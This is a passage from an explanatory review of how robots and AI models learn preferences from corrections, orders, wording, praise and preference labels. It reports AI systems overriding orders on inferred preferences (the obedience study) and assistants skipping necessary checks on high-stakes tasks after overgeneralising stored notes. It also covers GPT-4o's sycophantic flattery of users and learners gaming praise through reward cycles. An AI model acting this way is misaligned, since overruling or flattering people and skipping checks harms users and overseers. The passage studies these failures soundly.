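Now suppose the owner pushes the arm away because it is too close to her, but the robot's only features are path length and height above the table. Her push happens to lower the cup a little, so the robot learns to carry cups low. Updating one feature at a time doesn't help, because her distance from the arm isn't one of the features. Tracking uncertainty about the weights doesn't help either, because every combination the robot considers leaves out that distance.

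Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, used the person's effort to detect such cases. If she had wanted the cup lower, she would have pushed it straight down. The robot calculates the weakest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual one:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u_H\rVert^2 - \lVert u_H^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

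Here *u_H* is the actual push, *u_H\** is the weakest push that would have been enough, and *k* is the number of dimensions a push can have. Suppose she pushes in two dimensions, with 3 units of force downwards and 4 sideways. The squared strength of her push is 25. Pushing straight down with 3 units would have lowered the cup just as much, with a squared strength of 9, so the estimate is 2/(2 × 16), or about 0.06. If she had pushed only half a unit sideways, the estimate would have been 4. A high value means the known features explain the push well.

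To learn which values to expect, the researchers recorded twelve people deliberately correcting the cup's height, its angle or its distance from them. They then repeated the calculation with different features on the robot's list. The estimates were close to 0 when the corrected feature was missing, and higher on average and more varied when it was present. The robot can use these recordings to estimate the probability that a new push concerns a feature on its list, and it multiplies the usual update by that probability. If the probability is 0, the weight does not change, and the arm gives way and returns to its path, as it would under impedance control.

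Bobu and colleagues then tested the full method with twelve people on four tasks. When the robot lacked the feature that people were correcting, scaling down the updates gave significantly lower regret than always making the full update. When it had the feature, the two methods did equally well. Participants also noticed less unintended learning. The robot still does not learn what the owner wants, so she has to hold the arm away from her body every time. The method only keeps the robot from also learning a false preference for low cups.

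*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, a longer 2020 paper by the same group, extends the idea to full demonstrations and reports a case where it fails. Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to a table while keeping the cup away from their bodies. The robot had features for efficiency, the table and the laptop, but none for the person. When the demonstrations started from one position, the robot correctly inferred that none of its features explained them. When they started from another, some people's routes also stayed well clear of the laptop, and from one of these routes the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop.

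This is the same kind of ambiguity as in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The robot can detect that something is missing only if the known features explain the behaviour badly. Other people in the study took the short way past the laptop, and when the robot used all twelve demonstrations together, its confidence in the laptop explanation fell. A household robot with one owner might not get such varied evidence.

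The opposite mistake is also possible. When people were told to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula gave the highest score to lowering it immediately. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt at something the robot did have a feature for. With all twelve demonstrations, the robot identified the right feature.

### When people don't push

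These methods also depend on when people choose to step in. Many learning systems assume that a person corrects a robot only when it is about to make a mistake, and some treat the absence of a correction as approval. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such assumptions with 60 people. Each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the matching hole. Without corrections, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half the participants and in 25% for the rest. Participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it followed a script.

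People more often withheld necessary corrections from the worse robot and more often gave unnecessary ones to the better robot. A learner that takes silence for approval would therefore be more wrong about the worse robot. Wang and colleagues had expected the reverse, that people would trust the better robot too much and the worse one too little. They did find support for one common assumption, that people put in more physical effort when they correct more precisely.

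### Carrying a correction forward in time

A robot can also apply a correction beyond the moment of the push without estimating the objective. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) train the policy directly, assuming that a correction stays valid for a set number of future steps, *L*, which they call the preference horizon.

In their system, a person watches a simulated car or robot arm and sees a prediction of where it will go over the next ten steps if it repeats its current action. If the prediction shows a crash or another failure, she takes over. The system records her action as better than the agent's at the current position and at each of the next *L* predicted positions. Training then makes her action more likely than the agent's at all these positions, and also teaches the agent to imitate what she did while in control.

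In the laptop example, suppose the cup is about to cross the edge of the laptop and will be over it for the next five steps. The owner moves the arm sideways. With *L* = 1, the robot gets training examples only for the edge, so it has none to learn from for the middle of the laptop if it ends up there. With *L* = 5, it learns that moving sideways is better than going straight at every point over the laptop. With *L* = 10, the last five examples come from beyond the laptop, where the owner would have gone straight, so the robot learns to swerve there unnecessarily.

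Cai and colleagues proved a bound on how far the trained agent can fall short of the person:

$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_n) = O\big(\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}\big)$$

The left side is the person's expected return minus the agent's, and ε is the error remaining after training. δ_dist measures how much the situations the agent meets differ from those in its preference examples. It shrinks as *L* grows, because the examples include more of the places the agent is heading for. δ_pref measures how much the copied corrections differ from what the person would do at the later positions. It grows with *L*, so the best horizon balances δ_dist against δ_pref.

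In a driving simulator, where ten steps take one second, *L* = 4 worked best. The success rate rose as *L* went from 2 to 4, then levelled off and eventually fell. With a real person supervising and *L* = 4, the agent reached a 76% success rate after 10,000 training steps, 2,900 of them under the person's control. The best competing method reached 46% with 4,900 steps of human control. In tests with a simulated supervisor, the success rate was 81% with the copied preferences and 42% without them, so most of the gain came from carrying the corrections forward.

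All these experiments took place in simulation, and the method assumes that the person always knows the right action. Cai and colleagues set *L* to 4 for driving and for wiping a whiteboard, and to 6 for fitting a metal ring over a peg. Every intervention within a task uses the same *L*, although a correction to avoid a wide laptop should last longer than one to avoid a phone. A robot that knew which object the owner was protecting could stop applying the correction once the cup had passed it.

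## Orders to robots and requests for flights: obeying or inferring the preference

A push moves a robot arm directly, but a spoken order has an effect only if the robot carries it out. The robot can do what the person said, or it can treat the order as evidence of what she wants and act on that. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives one example for obeying and one against. A self-driving car should give up control when its owner tries to take over because it is driving too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches on manual driving by accident.

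### Orders from someone who makes mistakes

In Milli and colleagues' model, a person orders an action at each step, and the robot sees the order and then chooses an action. The two share the same reward but, as with the robot arm, only the person knows the weights of its features. She sometimes orders the wrong action. Her preferences never change, and in the simplified version they analyse, the action taken at one step doesn't affect the options at later steps.

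They compare robots on two measures. *Obedience* is the probability that the robot follows the order. The *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward it can expect compared with a robot that always obeys:

$$\mathcal{O}_n = P(a_n = o_n), \qquad \Delta_n = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a_n) - R(o_n)\big]$$

Here *o_n* is the person's *n*th order and *a_n* is what the robot does. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of 0, so any robot with a positive advantage must sometimes disobey.

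Suppose a kitchen robot makes its owner tea or coffee every morning. Her favourite is worth 1 more to her than the other drink, but she orders half asleep. With β = 1 in the earlier formula for noisy choice, she orders her favourite on 73% of mornings. The robot starts with no idea which drink she prefers, so its best guess is the one she has ordered more often, counting today's order. If the counts are equal, it makes what she ordered that day. If she orders coffee, coffee and then tea, it makes coffee on the third morning.

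| Order | Obeying gives her favourite | Inferring gives her favourite | Inferring robot follows the order | Autonomy advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73% | 73% | 100% | 0 |
| Third | 73% | 82% | 80% | 0.09 |
| Fifth | 73% | 88% | 76% | 0.14 |
| In the long run | 73% | 100% | 73% | 0.27 |

Milli and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. If the robot's model of the person is right, it does best by averaging over the preferences that might explain her orders, weighted by their probability, and taking the action that is best for that average. Following the order is always one of its options, so on average it never does worse than an obedient robot. In the long run, its advantage over the obedient robot becomes as large as possible, and by then it follows her orders only when they are right.

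They also proved that always obeying is optimal if and only if the person never errs. If she never errs, every preference that fits all her orders so far also makes her current order the best choice, so the robot has no reason to disobey.

The advantage grows more slowly with a more careless person but ends up larger. If the owner ordered her favourite on only 62% of mornings, the advantage would be only 0.06 instead of 0.09 by the third order, because the robot would learn less about what she likes from each one. The advantage would eventually reach 0.38 instead of 0.27.

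### How the robot estimates the preference

Suppose the robot's maker knows that 80% of customers prefer coffee and programs this in as a starting assumption. A new owner's first order is tea. By Bayes' rule, there is still a 60% chance that she prefers coffee, so the robot makes coffee. If the 80% figure is accurate, this is the right decision on average, but she might well return a robot that disobeyed her first order.

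A robot that uses a *maximum-likelihood estimate* would make the tea. It ignores starting beliefs and picks the preference that makes her orders most probable. Milli and colleagues proved that if any robot that infers preferences would follow a person's first order, the maximum-likelihood robot would too. It follows every first order that would be best under at least one of the preferences it considers, provided the designer sets a generous limit on the size of the weights.

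The maximum-likelihood robot also doesn't need an estimate of how careful the owner is. It only counts cups, so it makes the same choice whether it assumes she gets her order right 73% or 88% of the time. The estimate does matter for the robot with the starting belief. If that robot assumed 88%, its estimate of the chance that she prefers coffee would fall to 35% after her first order, and it would make tea. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that the theoretically optimal robot may not be the best one to build, since nobody knows exactly how often a given person errs.

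### A preference the robot cannot represent

These guarantees depend on the robot having the right features. Suppose the owner has ordered coffee eight times and tea twice, so the robot assigns a 99.8% probability to her preferring coffee. Then she gets a sore throat and wants tea for a week. The robot has no feature for her sore throat, so it treats her tea orders as mistakes and serves coffee five mornings in a row. On the sixth morning, she has ordered each drink eight times, and the robot serves tea.

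Milli and colleagues simulated the effect of wrong features, using ten possible actions and, in the standard setting, ten features. When the robot lacked features that the simulated person cared about, it disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When it had extra, irrelevant features, it was more obedient than with the correct list and eventually reached the maximum advantage over a robot that always obeyed. They conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

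They also propose a test for missing features. Suppose the owner chooses between small, medium and large coffees, and the only feature the robot considers is the amount of coffee. The large cup is best if she likes more coffee, and the small one if she likes less. No weight on this feature makes the medium cup the best choice, so a robot that infers her preference would never serve one. But she often orders medium because a large cup doesn't fit her car's cup holder.

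The robot first obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in the simulations. It then tests its features by working out, for each order, whether a maximum-likelihood robot would have followed it as a first order. With the right features, such a robot should follow nearly all of them. If five of the ten orders are for medium cups, it would follow only half, so the robot being tested concludes that its features are wrong and continues to obey. In the simulations, robots with this test did better than those without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

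The test would not have detected the problem in the sore throat example. When the only choice is between tea and coffee, some preference explains any single order, so the robot would have passed with a perfect score. Testing would also have ended before the owner fell ill. Milli and colleagues' recommendation is more cautious than their first theorems suggest. They say that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make sure robots err on the side of obedience.

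### What a request for one flight reveals

The kitchen robot learns only from which drink the owner names. People's wording often reveals more. A traveller who asks for "the JetBlue flight" could have called the same flight "the expensive one", and her choice of words suggests that the airline matters to her. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a listener that uses both kinds of evidence. It assumes that a speaker chooses her words partly to get the right flight now and partly to describe what she likes:

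$$P(u \mid \theta, M) = \alpha\,P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, M) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

Here *u* is what she says, θ is her preferences and *M* is the set of flights on offer. The first term is high for words that pick out the best flight in this set, and the second is high for words that describe her preferences regardless of which flights are on offer. α measures how much she cares about the present booking compared with later ones. The listener uses Bayes' rule to infer her preferences from her words.

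Suppose a traveler likes either JetBlue or expensive flights, with equal probability, and one flight on offer is both. She would want that flight in either case, and "the JetBlue one" would identify it equally well. A listener with α = 1 considers only which flight she wants, so it learns nothing about which of the two she likes. Suppose also that, when describing her tastes, she would mention JetBlue 90% of the time if she liked the airline and 10% of the time if she liked expensive flights. A listener with α = 0, which considers only the description, then assigns a 90% probability to her liking JetBlue. With α = 0.5, the value Lin and colleagues used, the probability is 70%.

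To collect real requests, the researchers paired workers from Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk as customer and assistant. The customer received made-up preferences over eight features, such as airline, price and number of stops. In each of six rounds the pair saw three new flights. In the first round the customer described the flight she wanted, and after that the assistant could guess or ask for another description. A correct guess earned 25 points, a wrong guess lost 100 and asking lost 20. The 813 games produced 2,568 messages, from "i like the flight that is $64", which is useless for any other booking, to "anything but american".

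Lin and colleagues tested their listener on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had understood each other best. After each message, the listener had to pick the customer's best flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three.

| Listener | Correct choices on new sets |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% |
| Infers preferences only from the flight requested | 52.8% |
| Infers preferences only from the wording | 57.8% |
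| Uses both | 59.1% |
| Knows three of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the rest | 60.2% |

A listener that only carried out requests would have to guess when given new flights. The listener that treated the requested flight as a demonstration and inferred a reward from it did much better. Wording helped most after one or two messages, because people tended to mention their strongest likes and dislikes first. Later they often repeated themselves, while each new flight they requested still provided some evidence about all eight features.

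The game made lasting preferences unusually easy to infer, because the customer's tastes never changed and she earned more if the assistant could soon choose flights without her help. Still, Lin and colleagues point out that "i like the cheap jetblue flight" might mean that she likes JetBlue, or only that the flight she wants is the JetBlue one. A hypothetical listener that always knew whether to rely on the wording or on the flight would have been right 62.9% of the time.

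### When guessing is worth it

When the kitchen robot infers that someone would like coffee and serves it although she asked for tea, it overrules her order and takes the decision away from her, even if it is usually right about what she likes. The flight assistant infers a preference where no order was given, and it could ask instead of guessing.

The flight game deducts 20 points for asking. An assistant that always guessed and was right 59.1% of the time would lose about 26 points per flight. Guessing is better than asking only if the assistant is more than 64% sure. The best listener in the study could therefore have booked some flights without asking, but only if it could tell which of its guesses were likely to be right.

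An assistant can also be confident about a user's preference without having permission to act on it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, give the example of a user whose dislike of sales pitches doesn't authorise an assistant to turn them down in her name. They tested whether language-model assistants respect the limits of the permission a user has given. In each pair of cases, the user had accepted a proposal only for certain situations, so the assistant should act in one case and ask in the other. Across four models and six ways of handling memory, no combination got both cases right in more than 43% of pairs.

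### One-off requests stored as lasting preferences

Many assistants now write notes about their users and read them in later conversations. An assistant that turns a request about one task into a general note makes the same mistake as the beginner in the mushroom example, who took a single command for a lasting preference.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) measured how often models record a user's instruction as a broader standing rule, and what this leads to. They gave five of Anthropic's Claude models small coding tasks, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the simulated user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The model then finished the task and wrote a note for future sessions. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the notes stated a standing rule. Of 599 notes rated, 93% were judged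 broader than the user's instruction.

A reasonable person might also take "you don't need to keep asking me" as a lasting request, at least for small chores. The results are harder to excuse in a second version of the experiment, where the user said "you should prioritize speed here" and only 32 of 575 notes tied the goal to that task.

Liang and colleagues then gave the models new tasks with much higher stakes, such as changing where a company sends its payments. In each task, the model could have found a problem by running a check or learned of a reason to consult the user. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With the notes about confirmation, Sonnet did so 66% to 81% of the time and Opus 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The habit also spread from coding to everyday tasks.

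Better notes would solve only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the two models the full transcript of the original chore instead of a note, the models still skipped the check in 10% to 60% of cases, although the transcript showed exactly what the user had been talking about. The tasks were simulations. The researchers also loaded the memory into every session, and an assistant that looked up only relevant notes might make the mistake less often.

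Requests about tone also spread to other tasks. In another experiment by Liang and colleagues, users described a painful event, such as losing a pet, and asked for kindness instead of advice. About 48% of the resulting notes contained a rule for judging the user's work. Sonnet 4.6 later compared pairs of poems, with the weaker poem presented as the user's. It preferred the weaker poem in 55% of pairs with the notes and 21% without them.

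In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) scored how much an assistant's stored notes loosened its limits on acting alone. For all four models tested, ordinary conversations produced scores in the same range as conversations containing a planted malicious instruction. This evidence is less direct because the score measures the notes, not the assistant's later actions.

### Asking, and storing the limits of a request

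An assistant can also ask what the user meant. Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, gave models pieces of information from earlier conversations and had them decide whether to store each one, use it only once, check it against an outside source or ask the user. For example, a request to use APA citation style for one report should not carry over to an unrelated report. With a plain prompt, the two Claude models wrongly chose to store something in 3% and 6% of 70 cases, and two small open-weight models did so in 17% and 24%. The Claude models recognised only half of the 12 cases in which they should have asked the user, and the small models recognised fewer. The test recorded only these decisions, and some cases involved outdated facts instead of one-off requests.

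If an assistant never stored requests, users would have to repeat themselves, as many already do. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test from real cases in which people had corrected coding assistants. Even with Mem0, a system that saves information from past conversations, the assistants violated 57.5% of the relevant preferences.

TellOnce turns a correction into a rule with a stated scope, conditions and exceptions. It doesn't store instructions for a single task, and it leaves a rule inactive if the meaning is unclear. In tests with simulated users and new tasks, it reduced violations by 3 to 42 percentage points compared with the strongest competing memory system. It also tells the assistant to put the user's current instructions ahead of anything learned earlier. A kitchen robot with that rule would still make coffee when its owner gave no order, but it would make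 tea if she asked for it on the first morning of a sore throat.

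## Praise and scolding: judgments of progress treated as reward

*Evaluative feedback*, such as praise, scolding or a rating, comes after the learner acts, whereas an order comes before an action and names it. The trainer doesn't have to be good at the task, as long as she can tell when it is going well. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learned from people's ratings and ended up doing the task better than they could. But praise is hard to interpret, because "good!" may mean that the action was right or only that it was better than usual.

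### The same step, praised or scolded

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After each step, the worker set a slider between −50 and 50, where zero meant doing nothing and labels marked treats, praise, scolding and a mild electric shock.

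The researchers told each worker that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. Each worker trained one dog for three walks. The dog behaved as described on the first two walks and always took the detour on the third, whatever feedback the worker had given. The table shows the feedback for the first step of the third walk.

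| Dog's first two walks | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when the dog had been bad before and to scold the same step otherwise. Individual responses varied widely, but feedback for the improving dog differed significantly from feedback for each of the other two. Earlier studies had found that trainers praise less as a learner improves, but that could also be because the trainers get tired. Tiredness can't explain this result, because all the workers had reached the same point in the lesson.

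### Praise as reward

Suppose a dog is four steps from the door of its house. Its owner gives it 1 point of praise for each step towards the door and takes away 0.5 for each step back. The lesson ends when the dog goes in.

A learner that treats these points as reward tries to collect as many as it can. Walking straight in earns 4 points. A step forward and a step back together earn 0.5, and the dog can repeat them forever, so it never goes in. Discounting doesn't necessarily prevent this. With a discount factor of 0.9, a dog one step from the door earns 1 point by going in but about 2.1 by pacing back and forth. It goes in only if the factor is below about 0.82.

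Researchers call such a loop a *positive reward cycle*. The owner could remove it by praising only the final step, or by taking away a full point for each step back. Without discounting, the second fix would make her feedback a case of potential shaping, like the bench on the walker's route, because the dog would lose on the way back exactly what it gained on the way out. But as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out, the classical guarantee for potential shaping requires fixed potentials, and human feedback shifts during training.

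*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presented TAMER, a method that picks the action with the highest predicted feedback, regardless of what might follow. In the example, TAMER predicts 1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, so the dog walks straight in.

This works because the owner thinks ahead and praises steps that lead to the door. If she gave the dog a biscuit only once it was inside, TAMER would predict no reward for any action three steps from the door, and the dog would have no reason to approach. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) confirmed in a simulated grid that TAMER does badly when trainers reward only immediate results.

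TAMER can also go wrong when praise gets weaker. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to train a small wheeled robot. They gave the robot a rapid series of rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. Suppose the series of rewards had raised the robot's estimate of the reward for staying still to 5, and its estimate for driving was 3. A single reward of 1 pulls the estimate for staying still down towards 1, and once that estimate falls below 3, the robot drives.

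### Praise as a label on the right action

Advise, the method that Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) proposed in *Policy Shaping*, treats feedback as a label on the policy and allows for trainers who sometimes press the wrong button. If a trainer gives the correct label with probability *C*, the learner calculates the probability that an action is right as

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

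where Δ is the number of times she has called the action right minus the number of times she has called it wrong. With *C* = 0.8, three "rights" and one "wrong" give a probability of 94%.

Labels don't add up along a route, so the dog gains nothing by pacing, and the count doesn't change if praise stops. But the formula gives old and new labels the same weight, so it treats a change of mind as a series of mistaken labels. Suppose the dog's owner praises the detour five times while the dog is learning to avoid the green squares. The probability that the detour is right rises to 99.9%. Once the dog knows the shorter route, she scolds it for taking the detour. One scolding lowers the probability only to 99.6%, and she would have to scold the dog five times in all to bring it back to 50%.

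### Praise as a judgment of improvement

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed a third reading in a method called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It treats feedback as the advantage of an action over the learner's current behaviour:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

Here *Q* is the return from taking action *a* and then behaving as usual, and *V* is the return from behaving as usual throughout. The optimal advantage instead compares the action with the best possible behaviour. A learner can also infer this advantage from pairwise comparisons.

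Suppose the route through the green squares has a return of 0, the detour 6 and the short route 10. The detour then has an advantage of 6 for a dog that always walks through the green squares, 0 for a dog that always takes the detour, and −4 for a dog that always takes the short route. The detour's optimal advantage is −4 for all three dogs, so an owner who judged by that standard would scold them equally for taking it.

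The dog experiment fits the COACH reading only in part. People switched from scolding to praise when the dog had been bad before. Under that reading, they should also have stayed silent with the dog that had taken the detour all along, but they scolded it at least as much as the one that had got worse. Perhaps they were annoyed that it had ignored them twice, or perhaps they were judging it partly against the best route.

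COACH uses the feedback *f* directly to change the policy:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}\,f$$

The numbers θ determine how likely the learner is to take each action. Moving θ in the direction of the gradient ∇π(*s*,*a*) makes the action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, scolding moves it the opposite way, and silence leaves it unchanged. The factor α sets the size of each change. Dividing by π(*s*,*a*), the action's current probability, compensates for common actions receiving feedback more often.

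This suits feedback that fades as the learner improves. Suppose the dog still chooses between the short route and the green squares. If it takes the short route on 10% of walks, its usual return is 1 and the short route has an advantage of 9. The advantage falls to 5 at 50%, 1 at 90%, and 0 once the dog always takes the short route. An owner who praises improvement therefore gives less and less praise and eventually stops. COACH keeps the habit, whereas a learner that treated praise as reward would learn that the short route was no longer worth taking.

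MacGlashan and colleagues showed that if feedback matches the advantage on average, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. They also compared COACH with other learners in a simulated version of the dog task, running each combination 99 times. One of these learners was Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, which treated the feedback as reward.

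| Learner | Rewards only for results | Praise for right actions | Praise for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Learned the task | Did poorly because of reward cycles | Slow, and 14% of runs still did poorly after 100 attempts |
| TAMER | Could fail to learn | Best | 29% of runs never improved |
| COACH | Poor, but reasonable when feedback also affected earlier actions | Nearly as good as TAMER | Best |

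Each method did well with the kind of feedback its designers had assumed. COACH did best with kinds it wasn't designed for, though the results come from simulated trainers who followed each feedback scheme exactly.

The researchers also used COACH to teach the wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but not the two that combined several lessons, such as going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used the fading praise that COACH can handle, so the test didn't show how well COACH would work for an ordinary owner.

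Shah and colleagues found that COACH ignores discounting. Suppose turning right gives a reward of 10 immediately, and turning left gives 4 immediately and 10 one step later. Turning left is better only if the discount factor is above 0.6, but COACH learns to turn left whatever the discount factor. They proved that a version with discounting converges whether the feedback is based on reward, on whether the action is right, or on the advantage.

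Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, predicted that COACH would make settled habits hard to correct, but did not test this. With the usual formula for turning θ into probabilities, scolding an action that the dog takes 99% of the time changes its preference only a fiftieth as much as scolding one it takes 50% of the time. The version of COACH on the wheeled robot changes preferences directly, which should avoid the problem.

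### Whether people mean praise as an incentive

People could avoid reward cycles if they thought of praise as an incentive and chose the amounts carefully. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people do this.

In their first experiment, 39 people trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Each person saw 24 single steps, covering every possible move on the grid, and responded to each on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to a few treats (1). The researchers also asked the participants which mixtures of punishment and reward they thought a dog would prefer to no feedback. Even by the participants' own answers, 36 of the 39 gave feedback that contained at least one loop a dog would find worth repeating. One such loop went up the path and back to the start through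 the garden, and earned 1.20 on average.

Fifteen people mostly rewarded steps in the right direction and punished other steps. Another sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. A dog that maximised their rewards could simply walk up and down the path.

In a second version, one group could use only physical rewards and punishments, such as biscuits and shocks, which might seem more like incentives than words do. The other group could use only praise and scolding. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of 40 people in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, a related study, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the message.

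Ho and colleagues also had 41 people train a single dog that improved according to a script. Praise for the steps along the path fell steadily, but after seven days of perfect walks it still averaged 0.43, close to the scale's mark for ordinary praise. If people had praised only improvement, they would have stopped by then. Feedback for the loop through the garden was no longer significantly above zero.

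This experiment also gives evidence about COACH's assumption that trainers can judge how the learner currently behaves. People's ratings of the dog's ability followed its true ability closely, with an average correlation of 0.93. Their ratings of its day-to-day improvement were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.49.

In the last set of experiments, the learners actually responded to the feedback. Some treated it as evidence about which actions the teacher considered correct, and others maximised it as reward. There were three versions with 180 people each, two with dogs and one with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet. People got both kinds of learner to stay on the path, but were much more successful at getting those that treated feedback as evidence to finish the task. The reward maximisers tended to stay outside and collect praise, and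 the better a learner was at maximising reward, the harder it was to train.

In simulations, a teacher who gave a large reward for entering the house and punished wrong steps could train every type of learner, including reward maximisers. People didn't switch to this approach when their own failed. They kept praising steps along the path, and in two of the three versions they gave some of the reward maximisers slightly more praise than other learners.

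Feedback was these learners' only reward, while a real dog also gets tired or hungry. In the example with the door, if the effort of each step took away more than 0.25 points, the dog would no longer gain by pacing. But a designer can't count on effort to offset the gain from every loop in a person's feedback.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI used a much larger source of evaluative feedback, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, to train an update to its model GPT-4o. The new version, released on 24 and 25 April, was *sycophantic*, meaning that it put too much weight on pleasing users. It flattered them, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

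OpenAI explained the training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals measure several qualities, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

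OpenAI was cautious about the cause. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account gave an "early assessment" that several changes, including ones to memory and fresher data, may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI said these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account compares training with and without the thumbs data, so they don't establish how much of the sycophancy came from it.

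They do establish that users' approval was part of the reward. The claim that training treated approval as what matters goes further and is an interpretation. It is plausible, because a reward signal scores approval as good in itself, whatever the reason for it. A user may press thumbs-up because an answer is correct or kind, or because it agrees with her. But approval was one signal among several, and OpenAI didn't report why users had pressed the button.

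The comparison with the pacing dog also has limits. The owner was right to praise each step towards the door, and the trouble came from adding up the praise. A thumbs-up for a flattering answer is misleading even on its own, so the other readings of praise would not solve the problem. TAMER would choose the answer with the highest predicted approval, and so would still flatter users who like it. Advise would record the flattering answer as right, and COACH would reinforce it whenever users liked it better than the model's usual answers.

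Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and usage, so a model that has learned to win approval is likely to do well in them. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It later said it would add one and allow testers' concerns to block a release. It also planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which could help if users come to regret the flattery they first liked.

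## Choosing the better clip: preferences over decisions mistaken for reward

A thumbs-up rates one answer on its own. Engineers also show people two short clips of behaviour, or two answers to the same question, and ask which is better. Training on these preference labels is the usual form of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which OpenAI used to create ChatGPT. Like praise, these labels may reflect either results or decisions.

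### Fitting a reward function to labels

The usual method assumes that people compare the returns of the two clips, σ₁ and σ₂:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\Big), \qquad \text{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is the earlier formula for noisy choice with two options and β = 1. If the returns are equal, the person picks each clip 50% of the time. If the first clip's return is higher by 2, she picks it 88% of the time, and if it is higher by 4, 98% of the time.

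The learner starts with a guess at the reward function *r* and calculates how probable that guess makes the labels people gave. It then adjusts *r* to make those labels as probable as possible. An agent then trains on the fitted function as if it were the true reward.

### Two clips with the same return

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that people don't judge clips this way. In their main example, an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Two clips each show two steps, so both have a return of −2. In one clip both steps are mistakes, and in the other both are the best available. Under the return model, people would choose between them at random.

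Suppose the bad clip shows the agent walking two squares directly away from the goal. It will have to walk the same two squares back, so the detour costs 4 points in all and the clip has a regret of 4. The good clip has a regret of 0. Knox and colleagues' rival model puts regret into the same formula:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big)$$

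It predicts that people will choose the good clip 98% of the time.

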